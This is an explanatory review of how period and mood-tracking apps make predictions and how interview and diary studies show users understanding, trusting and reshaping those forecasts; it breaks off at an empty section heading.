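# How people understand AI predictions in health apps: what interview studies find about explanations, trust and personal data

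## How health apps turn personal data into predictions, and how their users are studied

Consumer health apps run on phones, watches and rings. They record information about a person's body or mind and use it to estimate things the person has not entered, such as when their next period will start, how stressed they are this afternoon, or what might be causing repeated headaches. These estimates are called predictions, and predictions about the future are called forecasts. Some of the data come from logging, in which users enter a period date, a mood or a symptom by hand. The rest come from passive sensing, in which the device collects data such as heart rate automatically.

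Menstrual cycle trackers are the most familiar of these apps. Flo, one of the largest, has 81 million monthly active users, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Privacy Review*. Cycle trackers predict the next period, the day of ovulation and the "fertile window", the six days or so in which sex can lead to pregnancy. Many now also predict moods and premenstrual symptoms. Mood and stress apps estimate a user's state of mind from questionnaires or sensor data. Users of symptom checkers answer a series of questions and get a list of conditions that might explain their answers. Other predictions use body measurements from wearables. WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, combines skin temperature, heart rate and breathing rate with logged bleeding to predict a range of days for the next period rather than a single date.

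The categories overlap. Flo, for example, accepts temperature readings from watches and rings, offers a symptom checker to paying users and invites them to log sleep, energy and exercise. When testers for the Mozilla Foundation logged cramps, a chatbot in the app asked whether the pain was dull or sharp and whether painkillers helped.

### Predictions with and without an outside check

Users of a period tracker can see within weeks whether a forecast was right, because the start of their period provides the ground truth, the fact against which a prediction is checked. Researchers can also test these forecasts. *Period tracker applications* (Worsfold, Marriott and colleagues, 2021) created five fictional users from real cycle data and entered their histories into ten popular apps in June and July 2020. After five cycles, all ten apps predicted the right date for the user whose cycles always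 lasted 28 days. For three users with mildly varying cycles, most predicted dates were a day or two early. For an irregular user, they were 2 to 8 days late.

Those errors are weaker evidence about the apps than they seem. In each of the three mildly varying profiles, the sixth cycle happened to be longer than the average of the previous five, so any app that uses averages would have predicted too early a date. The irregular user had cycles of 31, 39, 30, 27 and 34 days and then one of 26, which no reasonable calculation from the first five would have predicted.

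Ovulation predictions are harder to check. Hormone tests or temperature readings can date ovulation, but a user who logs only bleeding has nothing to compare the prediction with and would probably never notice an error of several days. For the four more regular profiles, Worsfold and colleagues found that 3 of 36 ovulation predictions were exactly right and two thirds were two to nine days early.

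In *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, a study of people who use cycle trackers, Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026) point out that only users know what their mood actually is, so a mood prediction can be checked only against the user's own report. If the user sees the forecast first, it may influence both the feeling and what the user enters in the app, and that entry feeds later forecasts. Zhou and colleagues call this mutual shaping of predictions, feelings and entries "human-AI entanglement". A mismatch, meaning a prediction that disagrees with what the user feels or remembers, therefore has different consequences for period and mood predictions. A period that starts four days late shows that the forecast was wrong, but someone who feels cheerful on a day with a low-mood forecast can either conclude that the app is wrong or start to question the feeling.

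### From logged dates to a forecast

The simplest way to predict the next period uses only calendar dates. The user marks the days of bleeding, and the app groups neighbouring days into one period. It measures cycle length by counting the days from the start of one period through the day before the next one starts. It then works out a typical length from past cycles and adds it to the date the current cycle began.

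Some companies describe their version of this rule. Clue, the Berlin company behind one of the best-known trackers, explains on its help page *How are my predictions and averages calculated?* that it bases predictions on the last 12 cycles, which lets them follow changes in the user's body. To predict ovulation, Clue counts back 13 days from the predicted next period, unless the user has logged a positive ovulation test or temperature data that shift the result. Any error in the period date therefore carries over into the ovulation date. Bevel's app uses the median of the past six periods, according to its *Cycle Common Questions*. Google's health app starts from the averages users enter at setup and moves to their logged periods as these accumulate.

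Whether an app uses the mean or the median matters when a user forgets an entry. Suppose a user whose cycles always last 28 days forgets to log one period. The app then counts two cycles as one, so it holds five cycles of 28 days and one of 56. The mean is (5 × 28 + 56) / 6, or 32.7 days, while the median, the middle value when the lengths are sorted, is 28. If the latest period began on 1 March, the app correctly predicts the next one for 29 March if it uses the median, but predicts 2 or 3 April if it uses the mean. However, the median is slower to reflect a real change. If the user logs every period and their cycles lengthen from 28 to 34 days, the median of the last six cycles stays at 28 through the first two longer cycles, while the mean rises after the first.

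Clue lets users exclude an unusual cycle from its calculations, for instance after a miscarriage or emergency contraception. This helps with events users remember, but they may not know to exclude a cycle in which they forgot to log something.

Missed entries show up in cycle-tracking data. *SkipTrack* (Duttweiler, Asokan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 664,461 cycles from 43,683 people in the Apple Women's Health Study, a research project that collects cycle records from iPhone users in the United States. Most recorded cycles lasted around 28 days, but there were small peaks at 56 and 84 days, two and three times that length. The paper's statistical model flagged about 4% of recorded cycles as possibly resulting from missed entries. If these cycles were spread evenly across users, about four in ten users would have at least one in a history of 12 recorded cycles. In practice they must be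 concentrated among less careful users, which lowers the figure, but an app that averages 12 cycles will still often include one.

### A published model that allows for skipped entries

The most fully described attempt to solve this problem is in *A generative, predictive model for menstrual cycle lengths*, by Li, Urteaga and colleagues (2021), two of whom worked for Clue, the company that supplied the data. They took the first 11 recorded cycles of 186,108 users aged 21 to 33 who were not on hormonal contraception. They fitted the model to the first ten cycles and used it to predict the eleventh.

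The model rests on two assumptions about each user. The first is a personal typical cycle length, written λ, around which true cycles scatter according to the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. The other is a personal probability π of skipping an entry, so that the chance of s skipped entries in a row shrinks in proportion to π multiplied by itself s times. A recorded cycle that hides s skipped entries is really s + 1 true cycles end to end, which gives

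expected recorded length = λ × (s + 1).

If a user's typical cycle is 28 days, the expected recorded length is 28 days with no skipped entries, 56 with one and 84 with two. The data don't show the number of skipped entries, s, so the model weights each possible value by how well it fits. When a user's other records are all 28 days, a 56-day record fits one skipped entry much better than none. The model therefore treats it as two ordinary cycles, and its estimate of the typical length, λ, stays near 28 days.

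The same reasoning applies to the cycle in progress, where the forecast changes daily. Each day that passes with no logged period rules out one more cycle length, and the model shares out the probability among the lengths that remain:

P(length = d, given that length > today) = P(length = d) / P(length > today), for every d after today.

For a typical user, the forecast centres on about 30 days until day 30 passes. A second peak then grows near day 60, because the user may well have forgotten to log an entry. The probability of a forgotten entry varies between users. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, it was about 0.8 by day 40 for a user who had skipped entries before and about 0.5 for one who had not. They propose that apps use this probability to decide when to ask users whether they forgot to log, instead of sending daily reminders.

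They measured accuracy with the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, with each error counted in days. Squaring gives large errors more weight.

| Forecasting method | Error on day 0 of the cycle (days) | Error on day 40 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the user's past cycles | 7.50 | 21.9 |
| Median of the user's past cycles | 7.49 | 23.4 |
| Best of three neural networks on day 0 | 7.40 | 22.7 |
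| Model of Li and colleagues, assuming the user will log the next period | 7.56 | 14.8 |
| Full model of Li and colleagues | 7.38 | 11.8 |

On day 0, the full model beats a plain average by about a tenth of a day, which no user would notice. The gap on day 40 is large, but the comparison favors the model because only long recorded cycles remain by then. A fixed forecast of about 30 days is already wrong for these cycles, so almost any method that updates would do better. Updating accounts for most of the improvement (from 21.9 to 14.8 days), and allowing for a skipped entry accounts for the rest.

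The error is measured against the eleventh logged cycle, which also has skipped entries, so a model scores well partly by anticipating that people will forget to log. On day 0, the version that assumes the next cycle will be logged in full does slightly worse than the plain mean. This suggests that the full model's small lead comes more from predicting what users will log than from predicting when their periods will start, so it offers little to someone who wants to know when to carry pads.

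Typical errors are much smaller than those in the table. Among users with the steadiest histories, the root mean square error was 6.15 days, but the median error was 1.5 days. A few forgotten entries produce most of the difference. Passive sensing can also reduce the error, but it delays the forecast. Wang and Park report an average error of 1.65 days for a method based on wrist temperature, which can make a forecast only after the temperature shows that ovulation is over, and only in cycles with a clear enough signal.

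Duttweiler and colleagues object to the Poisson assumption. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so every user with a typical cycle length of 29 days gets the same standard deviation, about 5.4 days, however regular their cycles are. They give the example of a recorded cycle of 55 days, which almost certainly hides a missed entry if the user's other cycles lasted 28, 30, 29 and 32 days, but could be real if they lasted 24, 30, 46 and 28 days. Their own model, made for research on cycle patterns and not for telling users dates, estimates each person's regularity separately and is less confident about skipped entries when cycles are erratic. The objection seems right, and it concerns the people for whom forecasts already work worst.

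### What other users' data contribute

A new user has no history to average. One solution is to ask for a typical cycle length at setup, as Google does. Another is to pool data across users. In the model of Li and colleagues, each user's λ comes from a distribution that describes the whole population of users, so a new user's forecast starts near the population's value and moves towards their own as they log data.

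Suppose, for example, that the population mean is 29 days, close to the median in Clue's data, and the app gives it the weight of four cycles. If a new user logs two cycles of 34 days, the estimate is (4 × 29 + 2 × 34) / 6, or 30.7 days. After twelve cycles of 34 days, it is (4 × 29 + 12 × 34) / 16, or 32.8 days. The population mean always contributes to the estimate, but its share of the weight falls from two thirds to a quarter. Apart from its handling of skipped entries, the real model works much like this. Its starting values, before training adjusted them, amounted to a population mean of 30 days with the weight of six cycles.

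Pooling keeps one odd month from producing a wild forecast for a new user. It works least well for people who differ from the average. For the user in the illustration, the predicted date is more than three days early at first and still about a day off after a year. Pooling is less of a privacy concern than it sounds, because an app that has learned the population values can make a forecast for a new user without going back to anyone else's records.

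Mood forecasts can use other people's data in the same way, but it is harder to tell whose data a forecast uses. A message about how someone is likely to feel this week may be based on that person's entries, on what thousands of others logged at the same point in the cycle, or on both.

### What companies disclose

Companies rarely publish the methods behind their commercial apps. Zhou and colleagues, who used Flo, Clue, Stardust and Balance for part of their study, could not establish how any of the four used machine learning, because the companies did not reveal their models. Flo promises to be clear about when AI is involved and what data it uses. It also advises users to log at least three past periods and says that some logged symptoms may change the forecast when cycles vary in length. These statements include neither a formula nor a measured error. Flo's most prominent figure, that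 90% of users said the app accurately predicts the start of their period, measures users' opinions. Clue's help page is more specific than most, but it does not mention the model that Li and colleagues built on Clue's data, and the publication of a model does not prove that an app uses it.

This secrecy affects research on users in two ways. First, it makes it hard to tell which features count as AI, because a simple median of six numbers and a mood forecast that might come from a neural network look alike from outside. Zhou and colleagues therefore relied on their own impression of which features were AI. Second, it limits what researchers can say about explanations, meaning anything an app shows users about how a prediction feature works or why it gave a certain result. When a user describes how an app produces a forecast, researchers can often judge whether the description is plausible,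 but they have no correct answer to compare it with.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is a user's belief that the app's output is dependable. Reliance is acting on the output or accepting it as true, whatever the user says about trusting it. A user can easily have one without the other. Someone may dismiss the forecast as guesswork and still plan a holiday around it, while someone else may trust the dates it predicts but never look at the app. To study reliance, researchers therefore have to find out what people did, not just ask whether they trust the app.

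Over-reliance means accepting an output more than its accuracy warrants, so judging whether users over-rely on an app requires some idea of its accuracy. Worsfold and colleagues advise anyone without a regular 28-day cycle not to rely on the predicted period date, which could be as much as 8 days out. They warn more strongly about predicted ovulation dates, which were usually too early in their test. A user who has unprotected sex because the app shows that ovulation has passed may therefore become pregnant.

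The term "over-reliance" is harder to justify for mood predictions. Zhou and colleagues give the example of users who trust a prediction above their own bodily sensations. This is worrying, but there is no accuracy figure to show how much they should have trusted the prediction, which may also have drawn their attention to a real feeling they had overlooked. Calling this over-reliance is therefore a judgement about whether users' own sense of their mood should count for more than the prediction.

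### What interviews and self-study can show

Much of the evidence on how people understand these predictions comes from interview studies with 14 to 30 users each. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares questions but leaves room for follow-up, which helps when participants have never put their idea of the app into words. Prompts also help. Zhou and colleagues, for example, showed people screenshots from Flo and asked about them. Researchers then usually use thematic analysis, in which they label passages in the transcripts with short codes, group the codes, and revise the groups against the transcripts until they have a set of recurring themes. Zhou and colleagues chose the "reflexive" form, which accepts the researchers' own interpretation as part of the method. Another team could draw different themes from the same transcripts, and a theme doesn't show how many participants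 held a view.

Interviews are good at revealing kinds of experience and the reasoning behind them. In *A mixed methods exploratory study* of fertility-app users, people with regular cycles were mostly satisfied with the predictions, while people with irregular cycles were frustrated that the app did not adapt to them. Usage data might show people with irregular cycles giving up on the app, but not that they blame a lack of personalisation. Their explanation is worth knowing, though it may be only partly right, because the personalised model of Li and colleagues also did worse for people with variable cycles.

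Such interview studies cannot measure how common an experience is. If one user in ten has had an experience, there is a 23% chance that nobody will mention it in 14 interviews, and a 4% chance in 30. If 7 of 14 participants report something, the true share of users could be anywhere from about 23% to 77%, even if the sample is random. Participants are seldom recruited at random. Zhou and colleagues, for example, recruited people aged 18 to 35 through personal contacts and Facebook groups.

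Interviews also can't establish whether a prediction caused what a participant describes. If someone says that a forecast of low mood made them feel low, they may be right. But the forecast may have correctly predicted a mood that would have come anyway, or made them notice one they already had, or they may remember the days that matched and have forgotten the others. Diaries and field trials, in which people use an app for weeks and report as they go, reduce the memory problem. To separate the remaining possibilities, researchers need a comparison with people who saw no forecast, or a forecast unrelated to their data.

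Autoethnography, in which researchers systematically record and analyse their own experience, can capture experiences closer to when they happen than an interview can. Zhou and three colleagues kept journals for eight weeks while using cycle trackers, guided by questions such as "How do I feel today?", and saved screenshots of what the apps displayed. This can catch small events, like a change of mind over which symptom to log, that few interviewees would recall months later. But the four researchers are specialists in interaction design, which makes them unusual users, and they had already done the interviews and knew the results. They acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. They kept personal reflections out of their fortnightly meetings to avoid influencing one another, but this did not address any expectation they all already held.

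## Mood and symptom predictions in menstrual tracking apps: fourteen interviews

Before starting their journals, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 14 women about the predictions in cycle trackers, mainly those about mood and premenstrual symptoms. The participants were aged 25 to 34 and lived in Sweden, Denmark, Iceland or Germany. Nine had regular cycles, four had irregular ones and one had no periods. Thirteen still used a tracker. The researchers excluded anyone without experience of AI features, but one participant turned out not to know that her apps had any, and another deliberately avoided them.

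The interviews took place online, in Swedish or English, and lasted 24 minutes on average, which is short for so many topics. The interviewer asked about background, tracking habits and reasons for using an app, then about AI features and any explanations of them. Participants also looked at three screenshots from Flo, which showed a period prediction, a summary of symptoms and a fertility prediction. They talked through what they saw and how a user's own data would affect it. Eight of the 14 had never used Flo, so they were guessing about an unfamiliar app.

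### What participants understood

Most participants had a rough idea of where the predictions come from. Five said that accuracy depends on how faithfully the user logs. One participant, P3, assumed that if she didn't enter her period every month, the app would "make a worse prediction". Six knew that predictions have limits, such as assuming a regular cycle. P1 treated the predicted date as a good indication that might well be wrong. Seven knew that the predictions also draw on other people's entries. P2 remembered messages about how others may feel at the same point in the cycle, and P8 worked this out after opening her own app during the interview.

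Zhou and colleagues call this understanding intuitive and accurate, but "intuitive" is doubtful because many participants had relevant training. P1, P5 and P14 had studied AI, and P2 and P10 had studied cognitive science and interaction design. P13 had worked as an analyst on self-tracking apps that used AI, and P9's field was digital management. The other seven included a doctor, two teachers and a visual artist.

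| Idea that participants expressed | Of the 7 with a background in AI, design or digital work | Of the other 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy depends on the user's logging | 4 | 1 |
| Predictions have limits, for example with irregular cycles | 4 | 2 |
| Other users' data affect predictions | 6 | 1 |

These figures count what participants said in a short conversation, and they may have known things they didn't mention. The grouping is also rough. Still, the gap between the groups on other users' data is wide, and four of the six in the first group reasoned from their general knowledge of machine learning. Among the other seven, P4 said she had no idea how her data affected the predictions, and P11 was the one who hadn't known that her apps contained AI. A typical user is probably closer to P4 and P11 than to someone with a degree in the subject.

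The interview questions may also have influenced participants' answers. The interview guide lists examples of AI features, including insights based on "other users' collective data". If the interviewer read that example aloud, a participant who later said that other users' data mattered may only have been repeating it.

Participants were mostly right about how apps predict period dates, since forgotten entries and irregular cycles do make forecasts worse. P9's rule that "The more data you log, the more accurate it becomes" is true only up to a point. Clue uses the last 12 cycles, so after about a year each new cycle replaces an old one, and logging a headache doesn't improve predictions in an app that uses only dates. Nobody outside the companies can check participants' ideas about mood predictions, so Zhou and colleagues could at most call them plausible.

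### What they could not specify, and why some never looked

Participants could give few details about how the predictions worked. P13, despite her professional experience, said that "you can only assume". P14 guessed that the system was built on other users' data but could not tell whether those data influenced her own results. P9 had used her app for several years and realised during the interview that she didn't know how much she trusted it.

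The apps are partly to blame. For example, one explanation screen in Flo tells users that the app looks for patterns in the symptoms they log, which would have settled none of these doubts. But several participants had never looked for an explanation. P11 supposed that there was a quick guide but had not tried to find it. P3 seemed to think of an explanation as another legal document, saying that nobody reads "thirty pages of terms and conditions". P10 saw no need for an explanation because the predictions seemed right so often that she trusted the technology "whether it's AI or if it's fake AI".

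Zhou and colleagues argue that the lack of explanations may lead users to trust the apps too much. They propose showing notices when users log data, which is when Flo suggests symptoms without labelling them as predictions. A short notice there would reach people like P3 and P11, who will never open a help page, but it would do less for P10, who has no reason to question an app that appears to work.

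Seven participants had used more than one tracker, and P2, whose cycle had become irregular, checked several at once and averaged their predictions. Averaging makes sense if the apps err in different directions, but if they all calculate from the same logged dates in much the same way, they will tend to be wrong together and the average will be no better than any one of them. Most of the ten apps that Worsfold and colleagues tested were wrong together for mildly varying cycles.

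### Withholding data, and hoping it helps

Knowing that the apps learn from their entries made some participants log less. P5 avoided the more advanced features because she did not want a company to resell information about how she felt or when she craved sweets. P14 had noticed that the free version of Flo had no advertisements and concluded that the company probably made money by using her data. She said she would have entered everything if the only purpose were to learn about her period, but she left things out because a company was behind the app.

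If more data make better predictions, P14 gets less accurate ones by keeping some things private, but she cannot tell how much less accurate. The loss is probably small for period dates, since the app may not use entries about her sex life or state of mind to calculate them at all. It could be large for mood predictions, because the app has little data to work from. *Effects of stress on pain in females using a mobile health app*, which used Flo's records, explains that users can enter each symptom once a day and that the app does not record how strong it was. A week of mild sadness and a week of despair can therefore leave the same record, and users may be especially reluctant to log the despair.

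P4, P5 and P9 also hoped that their data would contribute to research on women's health. P9 said she was fundamentally against the app she used but took comfort in this possibility, and she wanted to know what her data had contributed to. Their hope is realistic, since researchers have used Flo's records to study stress and pain in connection with the Russia–Ukraine conflict, and Li and colleagues used Clue's for their cycle model. However, an individual user can't tell from these studies whether her own entries were included.

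### Noticing moods and seeking confirmation

P2 and P14 said the app had made them more aware of moods linked to their cycle. P14 said she had noticed physical symptoms without help, because "if you're in pain, you are in pain", but the app had drawn her attention to mental ones. She believed the effect had lasted and that she now knew herself better.

Her account is plausible, since irritability builds up gradually and is easy to blame on other people. But it does not show that the predictions were responsible, because someone who answers questions about her mood every evening will pay more attention to it even if the app never predicts anything.

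Four participants (P2, P9, P10 and P14) valued the apps for confirming bad moods. When P9 felt awful, she checked where she was in her cycle and was relieved to find that hating herself was not so strange. P10 wanted confirmation that it was all right to be sad, and she got it when the app showed that her period was due in a week. Knowing where she was in her cycle helped P14 understand why she reacted tensely to things she would usually take calmly.

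Zhou and colleagues treat this as validation from AI predictions, and they suggest that wanting it may contribute to over-reliance. In three of the four cases, however, the participants (P9, P10 and P14) already knew how they felt and looked up how far off their next period was. They could have worked that out roughly as well from a paper calendar, and they made the link between the date and their mood themselves. This is quite different from accepting an app's estimate of their mood over their own.

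Checking the app mainly on bad days can leave a user with a strong impression that it is accurate, even if it isn't. Suppose a user with a 28-day cycle believes, as P9 did, that things go downhill for the two weeks after ovulation. About half of her bad days will fall in those two weeks even if her moods have nothing to do with her cycle, so about half of her checks will seem to confirm the belief by chance. Good days in the same two weeks would count against it, but she has no reason to open the app on those days. She may then blame her cycle for a low mood that has some other cause she could do something about.

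### The "self-fulfilling prophecy"

Some participants said that knowing what to expect changed how they felt. P9 compared the predictions to a horoscope and called them "a bit of a self-fulfilling prophecy". When the app showed that she was ovulating, she thought about feeling worse over the next two weeks and became stressed.

P5 used the same phrase, which matches the study's title, about a time when she recorded her periods and feelings with pen and paper. She had found herself thinking that she ought to feel a certain way at a certain point in the cycle, when perhaps she didn't. She avoided mood predictions because she feared an app would have the same effect on her.

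P5's experience weakens the claim that AI predictions shape feelings, because her diary and her beliefs about the menstrual cycle were enough to do so without an algorithm. P9's case is partly similar, since the app displayed a cycle phase but the expectation of two bad weeks may have come from somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that P5's story points to causes within the person, but reply that app users encounter predictions more regularly than diary keepers do. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the interviews contain no comparison that could test it.

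P5's remark is also ambiguous. A prediction is self-fulfilling only if it changes the feeling, and she said that perhaps she didn't feel as her diary led her to expect. She may be describing pressure to feel something, which is unpleasant but different. The team's later diary study recorded several cases in which a symptom followed a prediction within hours, but it is also unclear whether the prediction caused the symptom in those cases. Experiments come closer to an answer, though their results are mixed. In *Premenstrual symptoms* (1977), women led to believe they were premenstrual reported more physical symptoms, such as water retention. *A controlled study of the effects of information on premenstrual expectancy* found no relationship between negative expectations and daily premenstrual mood.

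### When the prediction and the feeling differ

P10 described feeling sluggish and sad on a day when the app showed she was about to ovulate. She expected to feel wonderful at that point in her cycle, so she wondered whether she was in a depressive phase. She reasoned that if her cycle was not the cause, something else had to be. P8 said that such a mismatch would leave her "almost a little disturbed by this app". Only P2 and P14 responded to a mismatch by doubting the prediction.

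From this, Zhou and colleagues conclude that users mostly question themselves rather than the app, and they see a tendency to over-rely on it. The evidence for "mostly" is thin. They name two participants who doubted the app and quote two who did not, but P8's remark sounds more like a complaint about the app than self-doubt. P10 is the only clear case, and even she usually found an ordinary explanation, such as the weather, bad food or a third hangover in a row. Other participants may have said similar things that the paper doesn't quote, but readers can't tell how many.

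Zhou and colleagues report that some participants altered their data to reduce such mismatches, but they describe only P10. When the predictions did not fit her mood, she changed the dates of past periods until they did. Even when she knew she had bled for a long time, she would tell herself "maybe it was spotting" and edit the entry, which corrected the prediction.

The calendar rule shows why this works. Suppose an app predicts a period every 28 days and places ovulation 13 days before the next one. If a user logs a period starting on 1 March, the app predicts ovulation on 16 March and the next period on 29 March. If she then relabels the first two days of bleeding as spotting, the cycle starts on 3 March and both predictions move two days later, to 18 and 31 March. A user who felt flat on the 16th no longer sees that day marked as ovulation. But if 1 March was the true start, her next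 period will probably arrive two days before the predicted date.

P10 may have had good reasons for what she did. The line between spotting and a period is often unclear, and if her mood followed her hormones, a mismatch between her mood and the prediction would be some evidence that the dates were wrong. The app also gave her no other way to tell it that a prediction was wrong. But P10 trusted the technology because it was correct so often, and by her own account she sometimes overrode what she knew about her bleeding. She therefore produced some of that agreement herself, which makes her trust weaker evidence that the app was accurate.

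Her case shows that data entanglement can arise from deliberate edits as well as from changed feelings. The interviews don't show how common such editing is. Usage records would show how often people change old period dates, but not why.

### Participants who resisted the predictions

P5 refused to use mood predictions at all. She said that being told she usually felt bad at that point in her cycle might not be good for her. She and P8 both worried about coming to depend on an app to know how they felt, and wanted to keep their own sense of it.

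Others used the predictions but gave them limited weight. P8, P9, P10 and P14 recognised that many things besides the menstrual cycle affect mood. P2 and P14 were willing to think the app was wrong. When P10 received a notification advising her to eat chocolate and relax, she found it nice to know what she was supposed to do that day, but said "I'll still do what I want". Even P9's comparison with a horoscope implies some scepticism, since people often read horoscopes without believing them.

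The participants who resisted predictions were largely the same people who sought confirmation from the apps, so they can't be divided into those who rely on predictions and those who resist them. P10 rejected advice about what to do but wanted reassurance about what she felt. P14 credited the app with teaching her about her moods but doubted it when it did not match them, which is close to appropriate reliance.

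Participants' claims that an app did not influence them deserve the same caution as claims that it did. P10 said that she did as she pleased, yet she rewrote her own records to match the app. However, the study probably under-represents people who resist the apps' influence. Zhou and colleagues excluded people with no experience of AI features, and they note that volunteers may be unusually positive about these apps. Only one participant had given up tracking. Women who deleted an app because its messages about their mood annoyed them would have had little reason to answer an advertisement for the study.

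### How much mood varies over the cycle

If the menstrual cycle strongly determined mood, a forecast of low mood before a period would usually be right, and a user who felt cheerful that day would have some reason to be surprised. *28 days later* (Doornweerd and Gerritsen, 2025) reports that studies disagree about the link. Of 47 studies in a 2012 review, 25 linked negative mood to the premenstrual phase, and in most of those the low mood extended into another phase. The paper also cites an analysis of 241 million entries in a cycle app, which found that happiness fell before the period across cultures.

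The app was Clue. When users logged themselves as either happy or sad, about 25% of these entries were sad on average. The share varied by 5.5 percentage points between the best and worst days of the cycle, compared with 4.0 points over the hours of the day and 1.7 points over the days of the week. The variation over the cycle was a little over half the size of the drop in happiness on the day after the 2016 US presidential election. The cycle therefore matters for the average user, but it doesn't explain most of her moods. Even on the worst day, the share of sad entries cannot have been much above 30%, so an app that predicted sadness for everyone on that day would be wrong about seven times in ten.

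The influence that the interviewees described also affects the Clue entries. Most trackers display a countdown to the next period or to ovulation on the home screen, so many of these users knew where they were in their cycle when they recorded their mood. Part of the 5.5 points may therefore come from expectation. The dip appeared in all 87 countries with enough data, so local custom alone is unlikely to be the cause, but a widespread belief that women are sad before their periods could still contribute.

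Averages also hide large differences between people. About 20–30% of women of reproductive age meet the criteria for premenstrual syndrome, according to *Study protocol for the development of a digital menstrual cycle diary*, and 2–8% have premenstrual dysphoric disorder, in which symptoms before the period cause serious distress or disrupt daily life. Schleimann-Jensen, Sundström-Poromaa and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal dynamics of premenstrual dysphoric disorder revealed through predictive symptom networks*, analysed daily ratings from 90 patients with the disorder and 44 controls. The patients' average symptom score rose from 29 midway through the first half of the cycle to 69 in the five days before the period. The controls' average rose from 26 to 28, but the researchers had chosen controls without significant premenstrual symptoms, so this result is limited evidence about women in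 general.

Even the patients differed a great deal from one another. The pattern they shared explained 18% of the variation in their depression ratings, and individual departures from that pattern explained another 25%. Some had severe symptoms soon after ovulation, others only in the last days before their period. A message about how most users feel at a given stage of the cycle would therefore be a poor guide even for these patients, but a forecast based on a patient's own records could be useful to her. Zhou and colleagues count both kinds of message as predictions and do not report their effects separately.

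P9's expectation of two bad weeks is also plausible. Delray, Lewis and Hayes (2025), in *Tracking mood symptoms across the menstrual cycle in women with depression*, used an app to follow 352 women diagnosed with depression and found that mood declined gradually from 14 days before the period. For a woman with that pattern, two bad weeks would be a fair forecast. The interviews don't show whether P9 had this pattern, and she could hardly find out by checking her app only when she felt bad.

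Daily entries are the best available way to find out, but they have weaknesses too. People with premenstrual dysphoric disorder who took part in *Developing a Mood and Menstrual Tracking App* complained that a single entry for the whole day was influenced by how they felt when they made it. Memory over longer periods seems less reliable. Doornweerd and Gerritsen mention two studies in which participants recalled a negative change in mood that barely appeared in their daily ratings. The 14 interviewees spoke from memory, so some of the monthly pattern they described may have been weaker than they remembered.

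### Earlier interviews with period-app users

Women were checking their feelings against period apps well before companies advertised AI. For *A good little tool to get to know yourself a bit better*, Levy and Romo-Avilés (2019) interviewed 26 users, nearly all in Austria and Spain, between June 2016 and March 2017. Each interview lasted 45 minutes to an hour. They list verifying menstrual experiences and sensations among the main uses of the apps. Some users had learned from the logging categories that appetite, tiredness or sexual desire can change over the cycle. This supports the suspicion that much of what Zhou and colleagues observed comes from tracking itself and doesn't depend on mood predictions.

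Levy and Romo-Avilés also found that users with irregular cycles tended to blame their bodies or lifestyles when a period did not come on the predicted date. One woman, whose period was 18 days late according to the app while she was stressed about exams, said, "It wasn't the fault of the app but the fault of my body". Others found the record a relief. A 37-year-old who had always thought her cycle was extremely irregular discovered that her period was very late only every couple of months.

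In *Periods, technology and identity*, O'Brien and Garcia Iriarte (2025) report similar accounts from ten women in Ireland, aged 21 to 45, recruited through personal contacts and referrals. Ciara (all names are pseudonyms) had recently learned that she had polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder that often makes periods irregular, and her cycles could last 40 days. She said of the failed predictions, "it's not the apps' fault. It's just me". Aoife doubted that any AI could predict periods as irregular as hers. Enya and Sophie opened the app when they felt premenstrual, to check whether their period was near.

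O'Brien and Garcia Iriarte call this over-reliance and conclude that users see their own bodies as faulty. Their evidence for over-reliance is weak. Enya and Sophie had a feeling first, then looked up a date, as P9 and P10 did. Ciara and Aoife said they knew their predictions were unreliable, and they were largely right to attribute this to their irregular cycles. Not everyone deferred to the app. Keelin told the interviewer, "I know my body more than they do", and Enya did not trust the app's health advice because she could not see where it came from.

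The point about faulty bodies is stronger. Participants spoke of 28 days as the normal cycle length, although almost none of them had a 28-day cycle. *Menstrual Cycle Length and Patterns in a Global Cohort of Women*, which used app records from about 1.6 million women, found that only 16% had a median cycle of exactly 28 days. Someone who compares her cycle with 28 days will probably conclude that something is wrong with her, even if she understands the app well. Ciara, for example, correctly explained why her forecasts failed but still described the failure as her own.

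## Eight weeks of logging: how app design and predictions shape the data

Zhou and colleagues kept journals on their own use of cycle and menopause apps. These journals are better evidence of how logging works than the interviews, because some interviewees did not regularly log their moods. Zhou and colleagues were design experts who already knew the interview results, so they were well placed to notice the effects of an app's design, but also primed to notice predictions coming true.

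| Researcher | Cycle | App | Earlier tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Regular | Flo | Seven years with Flo |
| A2 | Irregular, with polycystic ovary syndrome | Clue and Stardust | Two months of trying out several apps |
| A3 | Past menopause, with bleeding timed by hormone treatment | Balance | Several years of logging periods in Garmin's app |
| A4 | In perimenopause, the transition to menopause, with no periods during the study | Clue in perimenopause mode | Decades of spreadsheets and apps, then a pause |

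Each researcher analysed her own journal and shared only the themes with the first author. This protected their privacy, but as a result the paper describes a handful of events and doesn't report how many predictions came true or failed.

### What the researchers recorded

A1 felt anxious one day and meant to log it in Flo. Based on a prediction, the app suggested "obsessive thoughts", and she logged that instead of anxiety. It seemed close enough, and she preferred it because it sounded more clinical and less negative.

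The apps' design affected entries even when no prediction was involved. A2 noticed that she chose moods by matching her feelings to the faces on the icons rather than the words, so different drawings might have produced different data. A3 found it weird that her app listed anxiety separately from moods, because she considers anxiety a mood. Of the 14 apps examined in *An evaluation of menstrual health apps' functionality, inclusiveness, and health education information*, 11 let users record only whether a symptom was present, not how strong it was. In the Flo records behind *Chronicling menstrual cycle patterns across the reproductive lifespan with real-world data*, a period with a start date but no end date counts as five days long, a length the user never entered.

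A1 and A2 were also selective about which moods they logged. A1 tended to record only those she suspected her cycle had caused. A2 decided towards the end that it made sense to log only moods that the events of her day could not explain. Logging this way biases the data towards showing a link between cycle and mood. Suppose a user feels low on one day in five throughout her cycle. She logs every low day in the week before her period, but only half of the others, because she blames the rest on work or bad sleep. Her record will show low moods twice as often before her period as at other times, and an app that looks for patterns will find a link to her cycle that does not exist.

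Doctors avoid this problem by asking for complete records. To diagnose premenstrual dysphoric disorder, they need severity ratings for every day of at least two symptomatic cycles, according to *Developing a Mood and Menstrual Tracking App*. A4 had a different problem, which was that she could judge a day as a whole only on the following day. She rated it then, but the apps were not designed for this.

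### How accepted suggestions change the record

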